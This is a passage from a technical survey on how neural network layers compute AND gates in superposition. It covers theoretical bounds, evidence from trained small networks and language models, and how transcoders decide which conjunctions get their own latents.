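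3 · ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 · ReLU(x − 2/3)

which gives 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3. Noise smaller than 1/3 therefore disappears completely. With these layers, a network of width about m^(2/3)s² and depth 2L can imitate a Boolean circuit with m gates per layer and L layers, on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep the circuit sparse throughout.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper estimate of how wide the stream must be. It assigns each pair of features a threshold unit that adds the readings of the two features and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a bias, as a conjunction latent would. The feature directions are random, and k of the m features are active, with k far smaller than m. For all the units to be right at once with high probability, the stream needs about 8k log m dimensions if the bias is 3/2, halfway between the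 totals for one active feature and for two. With the best bias, it needs about 2k log m.

The best bias is higher than 3/2 because the largest noise occurs in units that should stay off. An active feature can be paired with any of about a million inactive features, and the largest noise among those is much larger than the largest among the few active ones. For 100 active features out of a million, the formulas predict that the computation goes from usually failing to usually succeeding at about 20,000 dimensions with a bias of 3/2, and at about 14,000 with the best bias. Reading each feature on its own takes about 5,000 dimensions. These results hold for typical inputs. If an adversary picks the active features, the required width grows with k² instead of k.

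### A limit set by the number of weights

These constructions show that a few neurons can make a very large number of ANDs readable. Adler and Shavit prove a limit on that number by counting the information the weights must hold.

Suppose one network design must be able to compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs, with its weights determining which list it computes. For a fixed set of m′ input pairs, the network could output the ANDs in m′! (m′ factorial) different orders. The order matters in a real network because later layers read each result from a particular direction. Each order is a different function, so it needs a different setting of the weights. The weights must therefore have at least m′! possible settings, which takes log₂(m′!) bits, or about m′ log₂ m′.

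For a million ANDs this comes to about 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, the network needs at least 2.3 million weights. A square matrix with that many entries connects about 1,500 inputs to 1,500 neurons. In general, a network made of a fixed number of n × n matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ features, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

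This part of the argument holds for any activation function and any arrangement of the layers. The network may also be wrong on any fixed share of the test inputs below one half, because the proof uses only orders that differ from each other on many inputs, much as an error-correcting code uses only codewords that differ in many positions. Each test input contains exactly one listed pair. Without this restriction, a network could score well by always answering that no pair is present.

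The bound is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, because the weights then have to specify only which pairs of features are ANDed. For a million ANDs among 10,000 features, that takes at least 5.6 million bits if the network makes no errors.

The limit allows far more than one AND per neuron. By this count, a single 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of 8-bit weights has room for about 34 million ANDs, or 3,400 per neuron. But the same neurons can represent far more features than they can compute. If few features are active at once, n dimensions can hold a number of nearly perpendicular feature directions that grows exponentially with n.

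Apollo Research extends the idea from AND gates to whole small networks, packing many of them into one large network, provided that only a few are active on any given input. The number that fit grows roughly with the number of weights in the large network, not the number of neurons. A commenter later calculated that the noise in the published derivation grows too much from layer to layer, but added that a different way of placing the small networks seems to work.

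### Channels and feature influence

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their lower bound. It computes any list of m′ ANDs with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons and a fixed number of layers. Both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition, and the answers are exact when at most two features are active. Ignoring constant factors, a million ANDs take about 20,000 neurons, compared with a lower bound of about 4,500.

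The construction gives each AND its own computational channel, a small random set of neurons whose size is on the order of log m′. Both of the AND's input features add 1 to those neurons, which have a bias of −1 and so act as AND gates. The network then averages over each channel, which dilutes stray activity from other channels that share some of its neurons, and writes the result in compressed form for the next layer. The steps that handle every feature separately don't need wide layers, because the construction multiplies their matrices together in advance and keeps only the n × n products.

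In the random-subset construction, by contrast, connections are assigned by input feature. Each feature gets one random set of neurons, and the AND of two features can be read from the neurons their sets share, whether or not any output needs it. Adler and Shavit call these sets input channels. They use input channels for some features and output channels for others, depending on feature influence, the number of outputs that an input feature affects. In a layer that recognises people by name, "the first name is Michael" has high influence because it affects a great many outputs, while a rare surname may affect only one.

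The dividing line is an influence of m′^(1/4) outputs, which is about 32 for a million ANDs. A feature with this influence writes to about m′^(1/4) · log m′ neurons. Two such features with no AND in common share about log m′ neurons by accident, and each of these neurons fires when both features are present. One real channel has about as many neurons, so averaging can still remove the resulting noise. Above this influence, there are too many accidental overlaps, and input channels work better. There can't be many high-influence features, so their input channels don't overlap too much even though each feature writes to many neurons. ANDs that combine a high-influence feature with a low-influence one are the hardest case and need an extra gate that detects when two high-influence features are active together.

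Getting exact answers depends strongly on sparsity. Allowing v active features instead of two multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order v · 2^v · log m. For ten active features, v · 2^v is 10,240. These results also don't show that training produces such channels. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found them in small trained networks, while *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) reports a different, dense circuit.

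### Why polylogarithmic width does not break the lower bound

The two sets of results seem to contradict each other. There are about m²/2 pairwise ANDs of m features. The lower bound says that computing them all in a square network takes more than m neurons, while Hänni and colleagues need only a power of log m.

Part of the explanation is that Universal AND and the lower bound answer different questions. As Shi and colleagues explain, Universal AND is one fixed task, computing the AND of every pair, so the weights don't need to specify which pairs to compute. The lower bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any list of ANDs, and it covers most lists in a large family. It doesn't rule out a short description for one particular function, such as "compute the AND of every pair."

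Adler and Shavit note that the original version of the problem gives each input and each output its own coordinate, so only the neurons are in superposition. In the earlier example, each of the 65,000 neurons has a million input weights, for a total of 65 billion. Because such a layer is far from square, a bound on its number of weights implies little about its number of neurons.

But separate input coordinates can't be the whole explanation, because random layers also make all the ANDs readable from overlapping inputs. The remaining difference is the readout. In Universal AND, each of the 500 billion pairs has a read-off vector with an entry for each neuron, and these entries don't count as part of the network. A real layer has to write its results to the residual stream through its output weights. If the layer has n neurons and the stream has n dimensions, all the results share n² output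 weights. Those weights have to hold the information about which ANDs to write and in which directions. The lower bound applies to this writing step.

A layer can therefore make far more ANDs readable than it can write to its output. A transcoder is trained to match the layer's output, so it only has to reproduce the ANDs that the layer writes.

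## Do trained networks learn to compute ANDs this way?

The layers in the previous section have hand-designed or random weights, and training by gradient descent may not produce the same design. In small networks, gradient descent does find circuits that compute several ANDs on shared neurons. The circuit it finds depends on the loss, how many features are active at once and what the network has to output.

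### A dense circuit for Universal AND

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained a network on Universal AND. The network has 100 Boolean inputs, exactly three of them active at a time, followed by 1,000 ReLU neurons and a linear readout with one output for every ordered pair of inputs. Each input has its own coordinate and the readout has 10 million weights, so the only bottleneck is the number of neurons, with 4,950 different pairs sharing 1,000 of them.

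With three active inputs, only 3 of the 4,950 pairs have both members active, while 291 have one and 4,656 have none. A network that always output 0 would be right for almost every pair. To discourage this solution, Newgas weighted the errors so that the three cases counted equally. He also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

After training, each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. Each weight had the higher value with probability p of about 0.75, and there was no visible pattern in which weights did. The trained circuit is dense because every neuron has a nonzero weight on every input, whereas most weights in the random-subset construction are zero.

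To read the AND of two inputs, v₁ and v₂, we can sort the neurons into four classes by their weights for those inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and no other input active, the classes respond as follows.

| Class | Weight for v₁ | Weight for v₂ | Share of neurons | Neither active | Only v₂ | Only v₁ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | p² ≈ 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | p(1 − p) ≈ 0.19 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
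| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | p(1 − p) ≈ 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | (1 − p)² ≈ 0.06 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly AND, with each letter standing for the average activation of its class. A neuron in a small class therefore needs a larger readout weight, and the trained readout does give class C neurons larger weights than class A neurons. (Newgas gives the share of class C as p(1 − p), but the four shares add up to 1 only if it is (1 − p)².) Other combinations of the same four classes can produce any other truth table, including XOR.

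The combination also works well when other inputs are active. When v₂ is inactive, a neuron's weight for v₂ has no effect, so classes A and B1 have the same average activation, and so do B2 and C. The four terms therefore cancel on average, whatever else is active. With v₁, v₂ and one other input active, the average reading is 1.05 instead of 1. Most of the error is therefore random noise, which shrinks as the readout averages over more neurons. The random-subset construction, by contrast, needs a small p to limit its systematic error.

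With d neurons and s of m inputs active, Newgas estimates that the variance of a reading is of order s²/d for the dense circuit and s/(√d · log²m) for the random-subset construction. The dense circuit has noisier neurons but averages over all of them, so by this estimate its variance is lower when s grows more slowly than √d/log²m. The estimate rests on unproved approximations and describes only how the errors scale. At the size of the experiment, with natural logarithms, the formula for the random-subset construction gives a p of about 0.67, so that layer would hardly be sparse either. Weight decay is a second reason for the dense solution, because it favours many small weights over a few large ones. Even with as many neurons as pairs, the trained network did not use a separate neuron for each AND.

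The dense circuit depends on sparse inputs. With ten or more active inputs out of 100, training began to settle on other solutions, especially when the layer had no more neurons than inputs. One of them adds the two inputs instead of computing their AND. It outputs roughly 0.4(vᵢ + vⱼ), which is 0.4 when one input is active and 0.8 when both are. The value 0.4 follows from the reweighted loss. A score of the form a(vᵢ + vⱼ) has errors of 0, a and 1 − 2a when neither, one or both inputs are active, and the sum of their squares is smallest at a = 0.4.

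In an earlier forum post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas froze the ReLU layer at random weights as a control and trained only the readout. The loss was worse by only a constant factor, which makes the main result less surprising. So in this network, the large readout can already extract the ANDs from random neurons, and training the neurons mostly reduces the noise.

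### Channels in small trained networks

A network with less freedom in its readout gives stronger evidence about the neurons. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for the channels of Adler and Shavit's construction, in which both inputs of an AND connect to the same small set of neurons. Their first example has 16 inputs, 16 ReLU neurons and a single output neuron. The inputs form eight pairs, and the correct answer is yes if both inputs in any pair are on.

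Sorting the trained weights by pair clearly shows the channels. Among the neurons that push the output towards yes, the two inputs of a pair have nearly identical weights. For example, the paired inputs 3 and 11 both have positive weights on the same six neurons. Those neurons have negative biases, so each computes a soft version of ReLU(a + b − 1).

The channels overlap. Neuron 4 belongs to the channels of four pairs, so it also fires when inputs 3 and 4 are active, although these belong to different pairs. But inputs 3 and 4 share only two such neurons, compared with six for inputs 3 and 11, and the output neuron adds up the evidence from all these neurons.

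The neurons that push the output towards "no" work differently. Their weights on the two inputs of a pair tend to have opposite signs, so the inputs cancel when both are active, and the neuron fires when one is active without the other.

Adler and colleagues could recover the formula from the weights. They took the absolute values of the input weights and matched each input with the input whose weights correlated most with its own. This found nearly every pair as long as the network had enough training data to solve the task.

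The 16 neurons were enough to give each of the eight ANDs its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent produced overlapping channels instead because far more solutions have overlapping channels than separate ones. If so, finding ANDs on shared neurons in a trained layer is weak evidence that the layer had too few neurons to separate them.

They also tested how many ANDs the network could compute, with each AND taking four of 32 inputs. For each AND, they counted the neurons that push the output towards yes and have positive weights for all four of its inputs. With 64 neurons and only four ANDs, each AND had about 14 such neurons, compared with about 2 if the signs of the weights were random. This number fell as they added ANDs, and the network began to make errors at roughly one AND per neuron.

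Counting the positive weights explains where the limit lies. About 16 of the 32 neurons push towards yes. Each has 32 input weights, about half of them positive, which makes about 256 positive weights in total. A four-way AND uses four of these on every neuron in its channel, so there are enough for 64 pairings of an AND with a neuron, or two neurons for each of 32 ANDs. The networks started to fail when they had fewer than about two neurons per AND.

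Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks did not really compute in superposition. They add that networks with two-way ANDs can handle many more of them. The experiments are good evidence that training produces channels, but the networks fall far short of the thousands of ANDs per neuron that the theoretical limits allow.

A single yes-or-no output also allows a shortcut. The forum post *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* considers the task of deciding whether a first name and a surname belong to one of eight famous athletes, such as Michael Jordan. Its handcrafted solution uses six neurons, each an AND gate shared by four athletes, so every athlete activates three neurons. In a network with six neurons trained on the same task, a couple of neurons worked this way, but others had formed pairs that use a different method.

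In that method, each first name has a score and the matching surname has the opposite score, such as +3 for Michael and −3 for Jordan, or +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth. The first neuron computes ReLU(total score) and the second computes ReLU(−total score), and both increase the "not famous" output. The scores for Michael Jordan add up to 0, so neither neuron fires. The scores for Michael Ruth add up to 2, so the first neuron fires.

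Two neurons can handle any number of athletes like this, as long as no two athletes share a name. Otherwise the method can fail. For example, if the list contained Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and DeAndre Jordan, then DeAndre Phelps would also add up to 0. The result also doesn't identify which athlete was recognised, so a later layer could not use it to look up a sport.

Adler and colleagues found the same cancellation in their neurons that push towards "no". A trained layer can therefore handle a conjunction correctly without any neuron firing on it, so a search for neurons that fire on "Michael Jordan" would miss the gate.

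### The compressed-computation dispute

It is easier to test how far a network can go beyond one function per neuron with a task simpler than AND. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) used a network with 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. For each input x, the network had to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection added x to the output, so the MLP layer only had to compute the 100 ReLU functions, using 50 neurons.

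The obvious solution is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest. This gives an average squared error of 1/12 (about 0.083) per feature on inputs where the feature is active. The trained network did better, as if it computed more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They already suspected that it might not be true computation in superposition, because the solutions seemed to depend too little on sparsity.

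Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to a side effect of the design. The network stores its 100 inputs as random directions in a stream of 1,000 dimensions, and these directions overlap slightly. The residual connection therefore delivers x − Mx instead of x, where the matrix M records the overlaps. To reach the right total, the MLP layer has to output

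ReLU(x) + Mx

The second term is a linear mixture of the inputs that nobody had intended to include in the task. Bhagat and colleagues showed in several ways that it explains the gain:

- With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the solution that ignores half the features.
- A network trained with the mixture fell back to that solution as soon as they continued its training without it.
- With random mixing matrices the loss improved as the entries grew, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03.
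- The neurons' weights lay mostly along the 50 strongest directions of M.

Their account is incomplete, because weights they derived from M alone reproduced the general shape of the gain but not all of it. Shi and colleagues also point out that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars. Still, it is hard to explain why the gain disappears at M = 0 if the network was computing 100 ReLUs in superposition.

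Heimersheim, who worked on both of those papers, then found that changing the loss function does produce superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and with it the mixture. The network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest when trained with squared error. When trained with the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the solution that ignores half. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had this effect.

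Suppose a network has to compute 100 functions. If it computes 50 exactly and misses the other 50 by 1 each, its total loss is 50 whatever the exponent. If it misses all 100 by 0.8, the loss is 64 with squared errors but only about 41 with fourth powers. Higher exponents penalise a few large errors more than many moderate ones, so they favour spreading the neurons over all the functions.

The resulting circuit resembles the random-subset construction. Each feature has large positive weights on 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and small negative weights on the others, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activations that one feature produces on the neurons of another feature. In every case, the strongest output was then the second feature. The network also scales each output down to about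 81% of its correct value, which reduces leakage into the many inactive features that share its neurons.

Another small network, in Gibson's forum post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), also learned sparse binary codes over its neurons. Some training set-ups therefore lead to sparse codes, while Newgas's leads to a dense circuit. The experiments differ in task, readout and loss all at once, so none isolates the cause. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's task also has no ANDs, since each output depends on a single input.

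### Word pairs in language models

None of the small networks reproduces the conditions in a language model, whose features overlap in the residual stream and differ greatly in frequency and strength, and whose training loss rewards predicting the next token. Experiments on the small networks show that gradient descent can find shared circuits and that modest changes to the task or the loss can replace one kind of circuit with another. Experiments on language models are needed to tell which kind they contain, and the best-studied case is pairs of words or word pieces.

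Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched the Pythia family of open language models for neurons that detect 21 two-word phrases, such as "prime factors" and "social security." They trained probes limited to a few neurons to distinguish each phrase from text containing only one of its words. Many single neurons could do this almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven."

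For "social security," Gurnee and colleagues found three such neurons in one layer. Each also fired on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three separated "social security" nearly perfectly from every other token combination they observed. The sum works like the averaging read-off of the random-subset construction. Word pairs suit this scheme especially well because only one pair can end at a given token, so at most one of these features is active at a time, however many pairs the layer detects.

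Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in the early layers combine large input weights with large negative biases, as AND gates do. This indirect evidence fits shared AND gates better than the dense circuit, since Newgas's worked example of the dense circuit has a small positive bias.

The probe was limited to a few neurons, so the experiment can't show whether hundreds of others also encode "social security". The phrase can be read from the sum of three neurons, but later layers may not read it that way.

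Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same kind of test to compare neurons and latents on 1,500 two-word phrases. They selected these from a billion tokens of web text, choosing phrases whose words occur together far more often than chance would predict. For each phrase, they used 1,600 positive examples and 800 examples of each word without the other. They also counted how many of a neuron's or latent's ten strongest examples in web text contain the phrase, to avoid mistaking a neuron that responds to many phrases for a detector of one.

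Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, intervened on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, instead of probing it. They split words that its tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "poor" into "po" + "or," and measured how closely the model's late-layer vector for the split word matched its vector for the whole word. The similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or." To find out which component was responsible, they copied a component's output from the run of a successful word into the run of a failed one and measured how much of the gap between the two this closed.

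| What the two split words share | Copying the attention output of layer 1 | Copying the MLP output of layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second piece ("po" + "or", "err" + "or") | closes 53% of the gap | closes less than 28% |
| First piece ("fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od") | closes 1% | closes 53% |

So attention brings in information about the first piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the second. The same pattern appeared in all twelve models they examined, although in some it spanned as many as ten layers. In the "Michael Jordan" case, attention likewise copies the first name to the surname before the MLP layers act. But their method compares each word with a single-token version of it, so it cannot cover names like Michael Jordan.

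Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP layer does not work as a discrete lookup. When they multiplied its output by factors between 0 and 4, the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 at the normal strength and then declined, with no sudden step. But this gives little evidence about the layer's gates, because the output of a neuron like ReLU(a + b − 1) also scales smoothly, even though the neuron has a sharp threshold in its inputs. A test for thresholds would have to vary the strength of the two pieces before they reach the MLP layer.

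The evidence from language models is thinner for other parts of the theory. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites perturbation experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim as evidence that large models correct errors feature by feature. Hänni and colleagues place rounding layers between layers of ANDs for this purpose. In the forum version of the work on Universal AND, Newgas knew of no solid example of the dense circuit in a real language model.

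## Does a transcoder need a separate latent for every conjunction?

The simplest code for a transcoder gives each AND gate its own latent, but covering every possible conjunction this way would take impractically many latents. A transcoder can leave out most conjunctions, because they either never reach the layer's output or are too rare to affect the training loss. For the rest, codes that use fewer latents are less sparse or less accurate.

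Adding two digits shows why separate latents are hard to avoid. Suppose a latent reads the last digit of each number and helps write the last digit of the sum. There are 100 pairs of digits and ten possible answers. Two pairs with the same answer, such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, always differ in both digits. By the parallelogram constraint, a latent that fires on both must also fire on 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, which have other answers. Likewise, a latent that fires on 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 must also fire on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent that fires for only one answer can therefore cover only one pair, so an error-free addition table needs 100 latents.

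### The size of a complete table

A set of m features has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or about 5 × 10¹¹ for a million features. Nobody knows how many features a layer of a large model reads, but a million may be too low. According to Shi and colleagues, about 12 million of the 34 million latents in a sparse autoencoder for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet still fired after training, although some of these may overlap.

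By comparison, the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model has 10 million latents spread over 17 MLP layers, or about 590,000 per layer. That is enough to give every pair among about 1,100 features its own latent.

Sparsity is a second obstacle. If s features are active on a token, s(s − 1)/2 pair latents fire. Even if one layer could use that CLT's whole L0 of 88 active latents, they would cover the pairs among 13 active features. The 235 active latents of the Claude 3.5 Haiku CLT would cover the pairs among 22. Fifty active features would need 1,225 pair latents.

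Many latents would also fire by mistake. Li and colleagues give the exact distribution of what a pair latent reads when the feature directions are random. If only one of its two features is present, its reading (before the bias) averages 1, with a variance of about 2k/d for k active features in d dimensions. With 50 active features out of a million and a stream of 5,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.14. A threshold of 3/2 is then about 3.5 standard deviations away, so the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 5,000. But about 50 million pairs have exactly one active feature, so roughly 10,000 latents would fire by mistake on each token, compared with the 1,225 that should. A higher threshold would prevent many false alarms but would also silence some of the correct latents. (This estimate is an original calculation based on Li and colleagues' formula. The later calculations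 that cite no paper are original too.)

### Conjunctions that need no latent

A transcoder only has to match the gates that the layer writes to its output. Adler and Shavit's bound limits these to the order of n²/log n for n neurons. For 16,384 neurons, this is about 2 × 10⁷ gates (using a base-2 logarithm and dropping the constants), or one for every 25,000 pairs among a million features. Allowing 8 bits per weight raises the estimate to about 8 × 10⁷.

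A real layer may compute far fewer gates because its weights are also used for other computations, though a fixed set of gates with a regular pattern could exceed the bound.

Even so, a transcoder with 2 × 10⁷ latents would be very large. A layer with 16,384 neurons and a stream of 4,096 dimensions has about 134 million weights. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 4,096 weights each, so the transcoder would have about 164 billion weights, roughly 1,200 times as many. By the counting bound, the layer needs about 24 bits of shared weights per gate, while the transcoder uses 8,192 separate weights for each. Lindsey and colleagues likewise expect that a transcoder large enough to capture all of a model's computation would have many more parameters than the model.

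A transcoder also doesn't need latents for pairs that never occur together in the training data. The current token can't be both "Jordan" and "Phelps", and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 1.25 billion such impossible pairs. Many of the possible pairs are extremely rare. Suppose there are a million features, 14 are active on each token, and they occur independently. A given pair then occurs on about 2 tokens in 10 billion. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest CLT for the 18-layer model on about 3 billion tokens, in which the average pair would occur about 0.6 times, so there would be almost no data to train a latent for it. Real features have very unequal frequencies and are often correlated, so a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the co-occurrences.

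At the opposite extreme, where feature B never occurs without feature A, the transcoder also needs no separate latent for the conjunction. A AND B is then the same as B, so a latent that reads B alone is enough.

These savings apply only to the training data. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute a different function from the model and make large errors on unusual text. If the transcoder has no gate for a pair, it can fail when that pair first appears.

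### Copying the layer's own code

A transcoder that copied the random-subset code could make all the ANDs of a million features readable from 65,000 latents, if at most two features are active. But about 940 latents would fire for each pair present, compared with one if each pair had its own latent. With ten active features, the code would need 17 million latents, and about 100,000 of them would fire on each input, compared with 45 if each pair had its own latent.

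How heavily the shared code is penalized depends on the form of the sparsity penalty. A penalty on the number of active latents is 940 times as large for the shared code as for a single latent. The ratio is smaller for a penalty on the size of each latent's contribution. If 940 nearly perpendicular contributions of equal size add up to an output of length 1, each has a length of about 1/√940, and their lengths add up to √940, or about 31, compared with 1 for a single latent. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty applies the function tanh to each latent's activation times the length of its decoder vector. It rises in proportion to small contributions and levels off for large ones, so it falls between these two cases. All three penalties are much smaller with one latent per gate.

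A code with one latent per gate also misses the layer's own interference. In the example of six features and ten neurons, the layer's reading of A AND B is 3/2 instead of 1 when C is also active. If the layer writes the extra 1/2 to its output, the transcoder is supposed to match it, but latents that each output exactly 1 for their own pair leave it as error.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how much extra width sparse MLP layers need by training 35 small language models with different layer widths and limits on how many neurons could fire. Making the layers about 2.3 times wider could offset a cut from 64 active neurons to 8, a mild increase that is far from quadratic. But those models could learn whatever function suited a sparse layer, while a transcoder has to match a function that a dense layer has already learned. The loss also fell by only about 2.6% with each doubling of width,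 so a model could lack many gates without a visible effect on the loss.

In a second experiment, they trained a dense layer to imitate one of these sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. A transcoder has to undo such a mixture without access to the original units.

Real models sometimes avoid the mixture when they have enough neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many separate blocks of neurons and sends each token to only a few of them. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching neurons for 20.1% of their two-word phrases, compared with close to zero in ordinary models. Ordinary models may depend on shared neurons partly because they have so few neurons.

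### Giving several gates one latent

A transcoder can save latents by merging gates, but the merged gates then share one decoder vector. Suppose two gates occur equally often, on a fraction p of tokens each, and never together. Their outputs are v₁ and v₂, with the same length |v| and a cosine similarity of c. The best shared decoder vector is their average, which leaves a squared error of

p · |v|² · (1 − c)

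If the two outputs are perpendicular, c is 0 and the error is p|v|². The transcoder would have the same error if it gave one gate its own latent and ignored the other, and it would incur the sparsity penalty half as often. Merging therefore helps only if the outputs point partly in the same direction. It is better than ignoring one gate when c|v|² is greater than λ, the penalty for each active latent.

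A merged latent for Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps would write the same mixture of basketball and swimming for both. Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a merged latent for them must also fire on at least one of the swapped names, Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. How much this raises the training loss depends on how often those names appear. If the data almost never mention a Michael Duncan or a Tim Jordan, one merged latent is nearly as accurate as two separate ones, but it could label a real Michael Duncan as a basketball player.

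Merging works best when a feature already groups the inputs in a useful way. There are 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, and a transcoder could in principle give each its own latent. The CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has 2,931 latents, across all layers and all types, that are prominent on these problems. A latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" covers 100 of the 10,000 problems. All 100 answers end in 5, so one decoder vector works for all of them. Other latents handle the rough size of the sum, and later ones combine it with the last digit. The transcoder still needs a 100-entry table for the last digits, but it doesn't need a 10,000-entry table of sums.

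### Replacing a gate with a sum

A transcoder usually has separate latents for features A and B because the layer also responds to them in other ways. It could approximate A AND B by adding a little of the gate's output to each of their decoder vectors. This needs no new latent and makes no additional latent fire.

The quality of this fit depends on how common the features are. Suppose that A and B are independent and that each is present on a fraction q of tokens. Write a = q + a′ and b = q + b′, where a′ and b′ have an average of zero and a variance of q(1 − q). The gate is then

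ab = q² + q·a′ + q·b′ + a′b′

The first three terms form an affine function, so a sum can reproduce them. The last term, a′b′, is uncorrelated with both a′ and b′, and no affine function can capture any of it. The affine part has a variance of 2q³(1 − q), while the whole gate has a variance of q²(1 − q²). The sum therefore explains this share of the gate's variance:

2q³(1 − q) / [q²(1 − q²)] = 2q/(1 + q)

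| Frequency of each feature (q) | Output of the best sum when A and B are both present (should be 1) | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2% |

At q = 0.5, the best sum is a/2 + b/2 − 1/4. At q = 0.01, the best sum stays close to zero even when both features are active, because larger weights would cause errors on every token with only one of the features. Those tokens are far more common than tokens with both.

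A sum does better if at least one feature is common. If A is present on half of all tokens and B on 1%, the sum explains about 50% of the variance of A AND B. For example, "the text is in English" might be common enough that a latent for a rare word could stand in for "this word in English text".

Correlation between the two inputs helps in the same way. Suppose that a fraction r of the tokens with a rare surname B also have the first name A. A latent for the surname alone can write r times the gate's output, which removes a share r of the gate's squared error. If 90% of the tokens with a certain surname have the same first name, the surname latent removes 90% of the error. A separate latent for the full name would remove only the remaining 10%, which may reduce the loss by less than the latent's penalty adds. A real AND gate in the layer can therefore have no latent of its own in the transcoder,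 even if the gate is common.

For rare, uncorrelated features with distinct outputs, none of the codes that use fewer latents works well. The transcoder either gives such a gate its own latent or leaves it out.

### Which gates training keeps

The transcoder's loss determines which of these gates are worth a latent. Suppose a gate is present on a fraction p of tokens and adds a vector v to the layer's output. Its output is perpendicular to those of the other gates, and a latent that fires exactly when the gate is present can reproduce it. Without that latent, the gate adds p|v|² to the average squared error. With it, the error disappears, but the latent adds pλ to the penalty, where λ is the price of each active latent. The latent is therefore worth

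p(|v|² − λ)

A gate gets its own latent only if its squared output exceeds λ, however often it occurs. If there are enough latents, every such gate gets one, even if it is rare. Otherwise, the latents go to the gates with the highest value, and among gates with outputs of similar size, the rarest are left out first.

Suppose that λ is 0.2 and that a small transcoder has to deal with five gates. The frequencies and outputs here are invented.

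| Gate | Tokens per million | Squared output | Error without a latent | Penalty with a latent | Value of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 50 | 1 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| "Michael Jordan" | 8 | 2 | 16 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| "Michael Phelps" | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| A rare two-word drug name | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| A common pair with a weak output | 400 | 0.15 | 60 | 80 | −20 |

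With unlimited latents, training would give one to each of the first four gates. The fifth gate causes more error than any other, but adding a latent for it would increase the total loss. With only two latents, training would give them to "social security" and "Michael Jordan", not to Phelps or the drug name. The drug name has by far the largest output but occurs too rarely to get a latent.

The ranking depends on λ. Lowering λ to 0.1 makes a latent for the common, weak pair worth 20 and one for "Michael Jordan" worth 15.2. If there are still only two latents, the weak pair now replaces "Michael Jordan". Lowering the sparsity penalty without adding latents can therefore make the transcoder lose a rare gate.

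Merging the two gates into one latent can change the result again if their outputs are similar enough. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the outputs for Jordan and Phelps have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If one latent fires on both names, its best decoder vector is 80% Jordan's output and 20% Phelps's. This leaves an error of 3.2 for the two gates together, compared with 4 if the transcoder ignores Phelps, and adds 0.4 to the penalty. The merged latent is worth 14.8, slightly more than the 14.4 of a latent for Jordan alone, so training would favor a latent that responds to Phelps with mostly Jordan's output. If the two outputs were perpendicular, the merged latent would be worth only 11.6, and Phelps would have no latent.

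The calculation is similar for a penalty proportional to activation, which the simplest transcoders use. With a decoder vector of length 1, the best activation is |v| − λ/2, so the latent's output is always too small by λ/2. When |v| is greater than λ/2, the latent reduces the loss by p(|v| − λ/2)², so a latent for a rare gate again helps less than one for a common gate with the same output.

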